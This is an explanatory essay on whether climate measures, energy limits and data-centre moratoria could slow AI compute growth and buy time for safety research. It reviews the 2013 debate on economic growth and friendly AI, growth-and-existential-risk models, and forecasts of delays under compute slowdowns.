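# Would climate measures and other policies that slow AI give more time for AI safety work?

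## The argument, and what has to be true for it to work

Advanced AI runs in large data centres that need electricity, land, permits and a connection to the power grid. Governments regulate all of these for reasons that have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. They price carbon emissions and restrict new power plants, and in 2026 some moved to limit data centres directly, with a halt on large ones in New York and a proposal for a national moratorium.

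Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have wondered whether climate measures and other policies would slow AI development as a side effect and leave more time for safety work. Safety work here means research and preparation to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including making it reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that more time matters because developers at each stage have to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity, and they fail if they run out of time. Carlsmith thinks this holds even if AI systems do most of the safety work.

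The argument that climate and energy policy could supply the time goes like this:

1. A policy with some other aim makes electricity or data centres dearer or scarcer.
2. AI developers therefore get less compute, the computing power they use to develop and run AI.
3. With less compute, AI capability advances more slowly.
4. Dangerous systems therefore arrive later than they otherwise would.
5. People doing safety work use the added time well.

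All five conditions have to hold. Each step also depends on the one before it, so if most of a policy's effect on power stations never reaches data centres, the policy can cause little delay.

### How electricity becomes AI

Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, and they measure the stock of machines in equivalents of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that all AI data centres together had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. The chips account for some 40% of a centre's consumption, and cooling for a large part of the rest. Dividing 30 gigawatts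 by 15 million gives about 2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so each gigawatt that data centres can't get keeps roughly half a million H100 equivalents from running. This conversion will soon be out of date, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year.

A frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, uses compute for three things: experiments that test research ideas, the final training of a model, and serving users. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ operations and a single chatbot response around 10¹⁴. One training run therefore uses as much compute as about a trillion responses, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users. Experiments use more compute than the final run. At OpenAI and at the Chinese developers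 MiniMax and Z.ai, final training took less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development.

Compute is also only one source of progress in AI. The other is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability from less compute. The two are hard to separate because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. A shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress too if most new methods come out of large experiments, but hardly affects it if most come from good ideas that need only small tests.

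Even without policies that slow AI, growth in computing power varies a lot for commercial reasons, so a policy's effect on it can be hard to measure. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 growth was about sixfold. It may have slowed further since, but that trend is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

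Growth this fast makes for a rough yardstick. A policy that permanently halved the supply of new chips would leave developers nine months behind where they would have been on compute, and one that took away a tenth would leave them about six weeks behind. Suppose a rule withholds a fifth of the electricity that developers had planned to use, and they replace half of it with their own generators. They end up with a tenth less compute, and the whole exercise has cost them those six weeks. Policies that lower the growth rate do more, because the gap keeps widening. At 2.5-fold a year a tenfold increase takes two and a half years; at twofold it takes about three years and four months. (These are delays in compute. Turning them into delays in AI takes a model of how capability depends on compute, and the models disagree.)

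Compute is also growing faster than the electricity used to run it. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten. These records have therefore grown about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. The ratio between them is 1.4, which is what a 40% annual gain in efficiency would produce. So even a complete freeze on electricity for AI would not stop compute from growing, because operators could keep replacing old chips with new ones that do more computation per watt.

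### Where the chain can break

Climate measures can slow AI or help it, depending on whether they make electricity scarcer or more plentiful. A carbon price makes fossil power more expensive, but subsidies for nuclear, wind and solar plants add supply, and a government that built a lot of clean power would help AI developers.

Even if a policy does make power more expensive or scarcer, developers may pay the higher price or generate their own. Ostrovsky points out that energy costs little compared with chips, so an operator who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Shortages of grid connections have already delayed AI companies, and many have responded by generating electricity at the data centre, usually from natural gas. xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days this way. Partly because of this on-site generation, data centres now use slightly dirtier electricity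 than they did in 2020, with about 65% of it nonrenewable, up from 60%.

The war in Iran was close to a test of how an energy shock affects AI, although climate policy didn't cause the shock. In April 2026 Epoch AI forecast that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of compute, but could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf. We can infer little from this forecast about a policy that kept developers from using gas turbines as well as the grid, which would constrain them much more than anything American developers have faced so far.

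If developers do end up with less compute, they still choose what to cut. A company that loses a tenth of its compute can limit usage and keep its experiments running, in which case capability might hardly slow. Or it can keep serving users, who bring in the revenue, and cut research. The argument works only if companies do something like the latter, and no energy policy determines which they choose. Meanwhile, algorithms keep improving, and the shortage might even push developers to make their methods more efficient.

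Slower progress at the affected companies would not necessarily delay dangerous systems. Developers in other countries may not be subject to the policy and may build them first, perhaps with less care. A slowdown could also create a compute overhang, in which chips or unused capacity to build accumulate and allow a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Temporary measures are the most exposed to this risk.

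Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that rivals must always race, and illustrates this with a simple game. Building advanced AI costs a player 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs everyone 10. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building alone therefore has an expected payoff of −1, while both players get zero if they hold back. Against a rival who builds, though, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10, so each player does best to copy the other. Grace says the numbers are made up, and with a low enough chance of disaster the game becomes an ordinary arms race. Still, it shows a weakness of accidental slowdowns. Two players hold back together only if both think building is dangerous, and a country whose AI industry slows because of its carbon policy gives its rivals no new reason to think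 so.

Safety researchers may not be able to use the extra time well. They too need compute for experiments, and many of them want to study the most advanced models, which would also arrive later. One objection to slowing AI that Grace lists is that safety work is best done just before the dangerous systems appear. On that view, a year gained early is worth much less than a year gained late, and the timing of a delay from energy policy would depend on the policy's own schedule.

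### Price, quantity and place

How a policy restricts electricity matters because developers avoid each kind of restriction differently. Some policies raise the price of electricity, some limit the amount available, and some rule out particular locations.

A carbon price on electricity doesn't limit how much a developer can buy. Its effect depends on electricity's share of the total cost of AI, and on whether a slightly higher total cost would deter anyone. Because demand is growing quickly and chips make up most of the cost, the carbon price would have to be very high to change what a frontier developer builds.

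A limit on new generation or grid connections is different, because paying more does not create more of either in the short run. Its effect on AI depends heavily on what it covers. Ostrovsky notes that AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, less than air conditioning or lighting. If a limit applies to electricity in general, AI companies can outbid other users, so households and factories bear the shortage while compute grows much as before. A limit on connections for data centres leaves AI companies far fewer users to outbid, and mostly pushes them towards on-site power.

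A moratorium, a temporary legal halt on building or permitting data centres, applies only in certain places, so the obvious response is to move the project elsewhere. The length of the resulting delay depends on how many good sites remain open and how far along the project was. A developer doesn't need a single site large enough for everything, because companies could link several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train one model across them. Ostrovsky expects that limits on the power available at any one location are unlikely to deter them. Relocation gets harder as the moratorium covers a larger area, and a halt across a country that holds a large share of the world's AI data centres would begin to limit how much capacity is built overall.

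### Side effects and deliberate slowdowns

If a carbon price slowed AI, it would do so as a side effect. Proposals meant to slow AI look quite different. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on the total compute an AI company may use for research and development, a progressive tax below that cap, and a further cap on individual training runs as a backstop. These measures target the experiments that produce algorithmic progress and leave the serving of users largely alone. Calero considers data-centre moratoria unattractive for this purpose, at least by themselves, presumably because a moratorium restricts a data centre regardless of what its chips would be used for.

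How long a slowdown lasts also depends on its purpose. A government that slows AI for safety can require some evidence of safety before ending the slowdown. A rule that holds back data centres until there is enough clean power ends when that power arrives, however far safety work has got.

Some political campaigns combine environmental concerns with concerns about AI itself. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) makes its case mainly on climate and water, but adds lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, urges readers of its *Environmental impact of AI* to talk with climate activists and organise a shared protest at a data centre. Defending a similar alliance in an online discussion in 2024, McRedmond argued that campaigners could win over people and policymakers who don't believe that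 AI will transform the world, because those people would only need to care about emissions. When another participant, Stephen McAleese, asked whether this would work better than arguing openly for limits on compute, McRedmond did not know.

There are few early statements of the idea that energy policy could change when advanced AI arrives. The earliest explicit one appears to be *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* (March 2022), a short post that traces the idea to a Twitter discussion in November 2021, prompted by a question from Matthew Barnett. The post makes the argument in reverse, saying that cheap energy from a large build-out of nuclear and renewable power would make machine-learning experiments cheaper and so bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work. Most climate campaigners would welcome at least part of that build-out. The post groups it with looser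 immigration rules and denser housing in technology hubs, and concedes that energy is the worst of the three for safety, because more researchers in one city might also help safety, whereas large experiments probably help capability more.

The post itself raises many of the points above as doubts. People worried about AI may have little influence on energy policy, energy policy may have little influence on the timing of AI, and the timing may have little influence on whether safety work succeeds. AI might also arrive before any energy policy can take effect. The writer found these objections underwhelming as a whole, but still found the argument's conclusion very distasteful.

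The argument builds on two older lines of thought. The first concerns the supply of chips. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argued that regulating the handful of factories that make advanced processors could delay the emulation of human brains on computers, and credited Berglas with a similar informal proposal between 2009 and 2012. This slowdown would be deliberate and have no environmental motive. The second concerns economic growth as a whole and begins with Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where "FAI" stands for friendly AI.

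## Slower economic growth: the 2013 debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the theory of safe AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grew up believing that economic growth accounts for most of the difference between the Middle Ages and the 21st century. In June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he asked whether growth might still be bad because it could bring dangerous AI sooner.

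The argument depends on a distinction between serial and parallel work. Serial work has steps that must follow one another, like a proof in which each lemma needs the last, so adding people shortens it little. Parallel work splits into pieces that many people can do at once. Yudkowsky reasoned as follows:

1. How the future goes depends mainly on whether someone builds friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues good outcomes, before someone builds the unfriendly kind.
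2. Friendly AI needs a mathematical theory of how a system can rewrite itself and keep its goals, and perhaps also a way to give it the right goals to begin with. Both take a long chain of insights.
3. Researchers can cobble unfriendly AI together from many pieces, so it parallelises better. It also gains more from brute computing power.
4. Growth adds people, money and computers to both efforts, but the unfriendly one turns them into speed more easily. Slower growth therefore puts off the deadline by more than it slows the safety work.

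Yudkowsky asked readers to compare worlds growing at 1% and 4% a year, and wished for one in which the deadline fell in 2055 instead of 2035. Faster growth would fund more safety research and produce more geniuses to do it, but it would do the same for AI research in general. Yudkowsky did not propose sabotaging the economy, which would probably achieve very little and could be risky. The practical question was whether a decent person should take or pass up chances to increase growth. Yudkowsky had a few ideas for doing so, including a national system of self-driving electric cars, and felt inhibited about promoting them.

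### The odds on each premise

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's post that the argument depended on too many assumptions. He listed five: that the kind of AI matters more than anything else for the future, that it will come soon and relevant work has begun, that a theory of stable goals decides the outcome, that serial depth is the main obstacle to such a theory, and that a 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how much AI work is done in parallel. He gave each no more than a one-half chance, and all five together less than 1%. Even if they all held, he guessed, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that loss by the 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, and Christiano thought the lower risk of war in a growing world would outweigh this by several orders of magnitude.

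Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into enough conditions, and that a moon landing would look improbable by the same method. He put the odds of the first claim at 5:1 or 10:1 in favour, the third and fourth combined at 2:1 to 4:1, and the fifth at 10:1 or better. The second seemed irrelevant to him because even 80 years would not be comfortably long. Treating these estimates as independent and multiplying the probabilities gives 51% to 66%.

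Yudkowsky and Christiano differed partly because they were answering different questions. Yudkowsky asked whether growth's effect on AI was positive or negative, and treated everything else as small by comparison. Christiano compared the size of that effect with the size of other effects. Anyone choosing an energy policy also needs to know the size, which Yudkowsky's odds don't show.

### A race between two projects

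An example shows how slower growth could change the outcome. Suppose a labour force grows 4% a year, and an AI project and a safety project each draw a fixed share of it. The AI project is fully parallel, so doubling its staff doubles its speed. It would take 50 years at its starting speed. The safety project is mostly serial, so doubling its staff makes it only 15% faster. It would take 33 years at its starting speed.

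A project finishes after ln(1 + *rgK*) / (*rg*) years, where *g* is the growth rate, *K* is the number of years the project would take at its starting speed, and *r* is the share of staff growth that turns into growth in speed. The value of *r* is 1 for the AI project and 0.2 for the safety project.

| | 4% growth | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI project (*r* = 1, *K* = 50) | 27.5 years | 34.7 years |
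| Safety project (*r* = 0.2, *K* = 33) | 29.3 years | 31.0 years |

At 4% growth, AI arrives almost two years before the safety work is ready. Halving growth to 2% delays AI by about seven years and the safety work by less than two, so the safety work is ready more than three and a half years before AI arrives, a net gain of 5.5 years.

That gain would change which project finishes first only if the two were already close. If the safety project needed 60 years at its starting speed, it would finish 21.5 years late at 4% growth and still 19 years late at 2%. Any carbon price or limit on power plants would also slow growth by far less than half for three decades. Cutting growth from 4% to 3.9% would delay the AI project by about three months and the safety project by about one month.

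The result reverses if AI is the serial project and safety the parallel one. If the two labels in the table are swapped, halving growth means AI is finished before safety. In support of this possibility, a commenter called jimrandomh argued that semiconductor research already had about as much money as it could use, so more funding would not have sped it up much and less might not have slowed it. Safety research was short of money and had plenty of parallel work left to fund.

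Katja Grace, who would later write the essay on slowing down AI, made the more basic objection that the example treats growth as a rise in the number of researchers. If population hardly changes, an economy grows because each person gets more done. Self-driving cars, for instance, would free the hours researchers spend in traffic. Each researcher then gets further along the chain of insights before retiring and leaving a newcomer to start again. Growth of this kind makes research less parallel, which should help the more serial project. In the example, *r* becomes 1 for both projects, so the one with less work left finishes first regardless of growth. The safety project finishes after 21 years at 4% growth and 25 at 2%, ahead of the AI project in both cases.

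Christiano agreed with Grace. With growth of this kind, the same number of people work in parallel, but each does a larger share of the total work. Yudkowsky's conclusion would then hold only if having fewer calendar years hurt safety research several times more than dividing the work among many people. Christiano conceded that a richer economy would also draw some people into AI from other work, but he thought the effect was small. AI has attracted enormous numbers of people and amounts of capital since 2013, but probably more because of its own successes than because of general growth, so this does little to support Yudkowsky's view.

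Wei Dai, a computer scientist and regular contributor to these debates, had a different argument for slow growth, which doesn't depend on the serial premise. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Unfriendly AI arrives first in both cases, with only 100 of the 2,000 units of work on friendly AI done. But growth leaves about 65 fewer years in which the ratio between the two efforts could change.

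Yudkowsky thought that the most likely source of such a change was the community of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb considered this the best argument that growth might be bad, but noted that the community might also grow faster if the economy did. The argument works as long as a 1% rise in economic growth raises the community's growth by less than 1%. owencb expected this to be true, but with little confidence. Dai and Yudkowsky both ended the discussion less sure that slow growth was good, though neither abandoned the view.

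### The cause of a slowdown

Christiano also made a positive case for growth. Speeding up everything equally would change nothing, so growth matters because it speeds up some things more than others. It speeds up what people are trying to do, such as improving schools, science and government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. A faster-growing world therefore has fewer wars before it reaches a given technology, and its people are better educated by then.

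Yudkowsky pressed for a specific way in which faster growth would make AI go better. Christiano suggested that someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system might be more likely to hold off, and that officials with fewer emergencies to handle might fund more careful research. Yudkowsky replied that the decision would come when science reached a certain level, and that faster growth would have left people fewer years to think before then. He thought the fair comparison was between our world and one that had reached 2013's level of development by 2003. Cutting ten years from the schedule would remove ten years' worth of wars and accidents but also ten years of thought, and neither side had a way to weigh one against the other.

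owencb added that prosperous societies spend proportionally more on things that don't pay off soon. Safety research is one of them, while AI has commercial uses and can find money in leaner times. If so, a recession would hit safety research harder. Other commenters made a related point about mood: people under economic stress think about the short term, and may take more technological risks to get growth back.

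The highest-scoring direct reply to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* came from a commenter called Kawoomba, who argued that the answer depends on why growth is slow. Research is such a small part of the economy, Kawoomba argued, that almost any other factor can outweigh the effect of overall growth on it. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that other effects could easily dominate research. Luke Somers preferred high growth and total peace to the opposite, arguing that companies would settle for limited AI tools more readily than a nation at war would.

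Kawoomba's point seriously weakens any argument that climate policy would affect AI through economic growth. A carbon tax and an oil embargo might reduce growth by the same amount, but the embargo would probably also lead governments to seek a military advantage. The effect on AI research is hard to predict from growth alone, so a case for slowing AI through energy policy has to directly examine how the policy affects computing power.

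### A formal model of growth and risk

Economists later studied a broader version of Yudkowsky's question. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a model of how economic growth affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. He later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up all technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely.

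They begin with state risk, which comes from having a technology at all, as with nuclear weapons. Each level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe per year, and this risk adds up over the years. A world that advances faster spends less time at each level. If a dangerous period carries a 0.1% risk per year and lasts a century, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Advancing twice as fast cuts that to 4.9%. A world that stops anywhere short of perfect safety eventually suffers a catastrophe, because it faces the same yearly risk forever.

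This helps only if safer technology lies ahead, and the next part of the model gives a reason to expect it. A planner decides what fraction *x* of possible consumption to allow, and gives up the rest for safety. With technology at level *A*, consumption is *Ax* and the yearly risk is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ. The risk therefore rises as technology advances, and falls if the planner allows a smaller fraction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so society can always use new technology to lower the risk without consuming less.

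The result then depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, people in a rich enough society value survival so much more than extra consumption that the risk eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth makes the decline come sooner. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast the economy grows.

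In their illustration, γ is 1.5, growth is 2% and the risk today is 0.1% a year. That risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, ten years at a standstill would lower it by about 0.65 points. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because someone who thinks ten more years of safety work would cut the risk from AI by several percentage points can accept the whole model and still want the delay.

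AI fits better under transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general rule for whether faster development raises or lowers this risk. If the yearly risk rises with the speed of development raised to a power ζ, then without any policy response, faster development lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. It makes no difference when ζ is exactly 1, because each experiment then carries the same risk at any speed. A good policy response raises the threshold to 1 + β/(γ − 1), once safety measures have begun. The threshold is 5 with the values from their illustration, so slowing down would lower total risk only if the yearly risk rose faster than the fifth power of speed. But they warn that this result relies on a safety measure covering many experiments at once for the cost of covering one. Monitoring sewage for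 new diseases meets that condition, but protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not.

In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they make an exception for experiments that become disproportionately dangerous when many happen at once. In that case, faster growth does raise transition risk, and the safest growth rate has an upper limit, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

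Much of the criticism concerns the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, a commenter called Carl described one such failure, in which countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they get. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a failure specific to AI. If an advanced system's values become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk, the shift to safety may never happen.

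Another objection is that AI could make the peak of the curve very high. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the case for faster growth would still hold then, and suggested flattening the peak instead by spending a larger share on safety without changing growth. *Book Review* finds the 2020 result mostly true of standing dangers such as nuclear war and less true of new technologies, a distinction similar to the later model's.

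*Summary* condenses a paper by the philosopher Thorstad, who objected that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, although technology probably drives the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model around technology and believe the new version avoids this criticism. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* judged the 2020 conclusions not very robust because they rest on a risk equation that vastly simplifies the world, and it advised readers with no prior view to move only slightly towards them.

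*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from the same family of models. If richer societies rationally give more weight to safety, then safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth. Both lessons can be right, because a society could support growth in general while restraining its most dangerous parts.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also include a counterexample close to Yudkowsky's case, in which technology keeps adding danger while safety improves only with time, regardless of growth. The yearly risk after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and grows as (1 + *t*)ᵏ. The chance of survival is 29% when *k* is 0.2, 13.5% when *k* is 0.5, and zero when *k* is 1 or more. Slower technology is better here because safety takes time that growth can't shorten, which is what Yudkowsky believed about friendly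 AI. The formal model therefore leaves the 2013 dispute roughly where it was, because the answer still depends on whether safety work progresses with time or with the economy.

Their main result also applies only when everything speeds up or slows down together. An energy policy that mostly held back large data centres would slow AI more than vaccines, and the model gives no general reason to oppose such a policy.

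### Is safety work still serial?

In 2013 nobody had a system much like the AI Yudkowsky feared, so a few people worked on the mathematics. Much safety work in 2026 consists of experiments on large models. Researchers train models with deliberate flaws to see whether a test will catch the flaws, or trace which parts of a network produce a certain behaviour. Many teams can do this work in parallel, and most of it needs compute.

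This weakens the serial premise considerably. Suppose the safety project in the example above instead speeds up by 0.8% for every 1% rise in staff, and has enough work to still finish at 29.3 years under 4% growth. Halving growth then delays it to 35.9 years, which is still later than the AI project's 34.7. The net gain from slower growth falls from 5.5 years to about seven months.

Some of the work still has to be done in sequence. Nobody can study a model before it exists, and a good experiment often depends on the result of the last one. New researchers take years to train, and legislatures and treaty negotiations have their own timetables. AI systems that do safety research could shorten the technical steps, but could not shorten the political ones much. Yudkowsky also thought that secrecy limited how much safety work could be done in parallel. In his view, a trustworthy government project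 with thousands of researchers might do more of it in parallel without leaking results useful for dangerous AI, though some work might still have to be done in sequence.

The other premise, that dangerous AI benefits more from computing power than safety work does, has held up better, although safety researchers now want compute too. It also suggests that slowing computing hardware would be better than slowing economic growth. A commenter asked Yudkowsky about a world in which hardware improved only 4 or 5% a year. He thought that world would have a much higher chance of survival, and he was far less ambivalent about slower hardware than about recessions. A slowdown confined to computing would not affect schools or most other research, so most of Christiano's objections would not apply.

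The supply of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while the world economy grows a few percent. Losing a percentage point of economic growth would therefore barely slow the growth in computing power, unless it also deterred the investors who pay for the chips.

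## A halt or a deep cut in compute: how much delay the models predict

Forecasters have modelled a complete halt in the growth of AI compute and a 90% cut in the compute developers have. Either would restrict compute far more than any carbon price or building ban is likely to, so the delay it caused would be an upper limit on what weaker measures could achieve. In one model, a complete halt in growth causes a delay of about nine years or about one year, depending on when the halt begins.

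### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

To estimate a delay in AI progress, forecasters need a measure of AI capability. Many use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, times them, and runs AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon.

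METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project would need less than two hours for the same work.

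From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, but recent growth is faster. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By then the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

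The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

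A tenfold increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the past growth was easier to achieve than the curve suggests.

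Naam's larger objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is that METR's tidy tasks make AI look more capable than it is. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own staff's work. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. That gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, and Naam thinks it is widening. If Naam is right, AI is further from any given milestone than METR's trend implies, and a slowdown in compute would have more time to take effect.

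### If progress depends on compute alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to the time horizon. Their derivation goes like this:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Doubling either has the same effect.
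2. Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*ᵃ/*A*ᵝ, where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *a* measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve.
3. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate *g*, the growth rate of *A* settles at (*a*/β)*g*. At that rate the extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty.
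4. Training compute also grows at *g*, so effective compute grows at (1 + *a*/β)*g*.
5. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates. This could happen only if each extra 1% of effective compute always lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, *s*. The horizon therefore grows at *s*(1 + *a*/β)*g*.

Everything in the last expression is fixed except *g*. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every fourteen.

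To check whether *s* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes built with the same methods, so compute varies while the algorithms stay the same. If *s* is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (a perfect fit would be 1). Llama models of every size had trained on the same amount of text, which makes the larger ones less efficient than they could have been. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer if the algorithms don't change.

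This support is modest because the test covers only two model families, the horizons for Qwen are inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues use the same slope to estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 3.5 a year. This is in line with earlier work, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

They then applied the result to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply growth close to the past trend until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend predicted. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slower period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even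 longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

This slowdown has a commercial cause, but a policy that reduced compute by the same amount would have the same effect in the model. The effect would be slightly smaller if researchers, as well as experiments, drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, assuming that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. With compute growing only 2.5-fold a year, their figures give a cut of about 40%.

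The basic model's most important assumption is that only experiments improve algorithms, which leaves out AI that speeds up its own research. In the model, a company that added a million AI researchers without adding compute for experiments would make no faster progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace without any more compute.

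Events since 2025 fit the model poorly. The world's supply of new chips has grown more slowly since 2023, but the time horizon has begun to double faster. If the two were proportional, the horizon's growth should have slowed too. Leading developers may have increased their own research compute faster than the world's chip supply grew, which would be consistent with the model. They may also have found better uses for the compute they had, or AI may already be doing a useful part of the research.

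The forecast dates are now outdated. A horizon of one working week in late 2026 has to double about twice to reach one month, which would happen in mid-2027 at the current pace. If the proportional rule held, halving the growth of compute now would delay that milestone by about seven months, compared with four years in the original forecast.

### A halt in growth

The AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, does let AI contribute to research. One of its milestones is the automated coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Runs of the model in 2026, using Kokotajlo's estimates for its inputs, showed what would happen if the compute for experiments and training stopped growing:

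| Growth in compute stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best people. Halting two years earlier adds about eight years to the wait for the automated coder, because a halt leaves developers with all their existing chips and so its effects build up gradually.

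In the model, about half of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, and without new compute that half stops at once. The other half comes from better algorithms. It slows over several years to about 30% of its normal pace, because roughly 70% of the growth in research effort comes from more experiment compute and the rest from more people. Over the first twelve years, algorithms improve at about half their normal pace on average, so total progress averages about a quarter of normal. Three years of normal progress, from the start of 2027 to 2030, therefore take twelve years.

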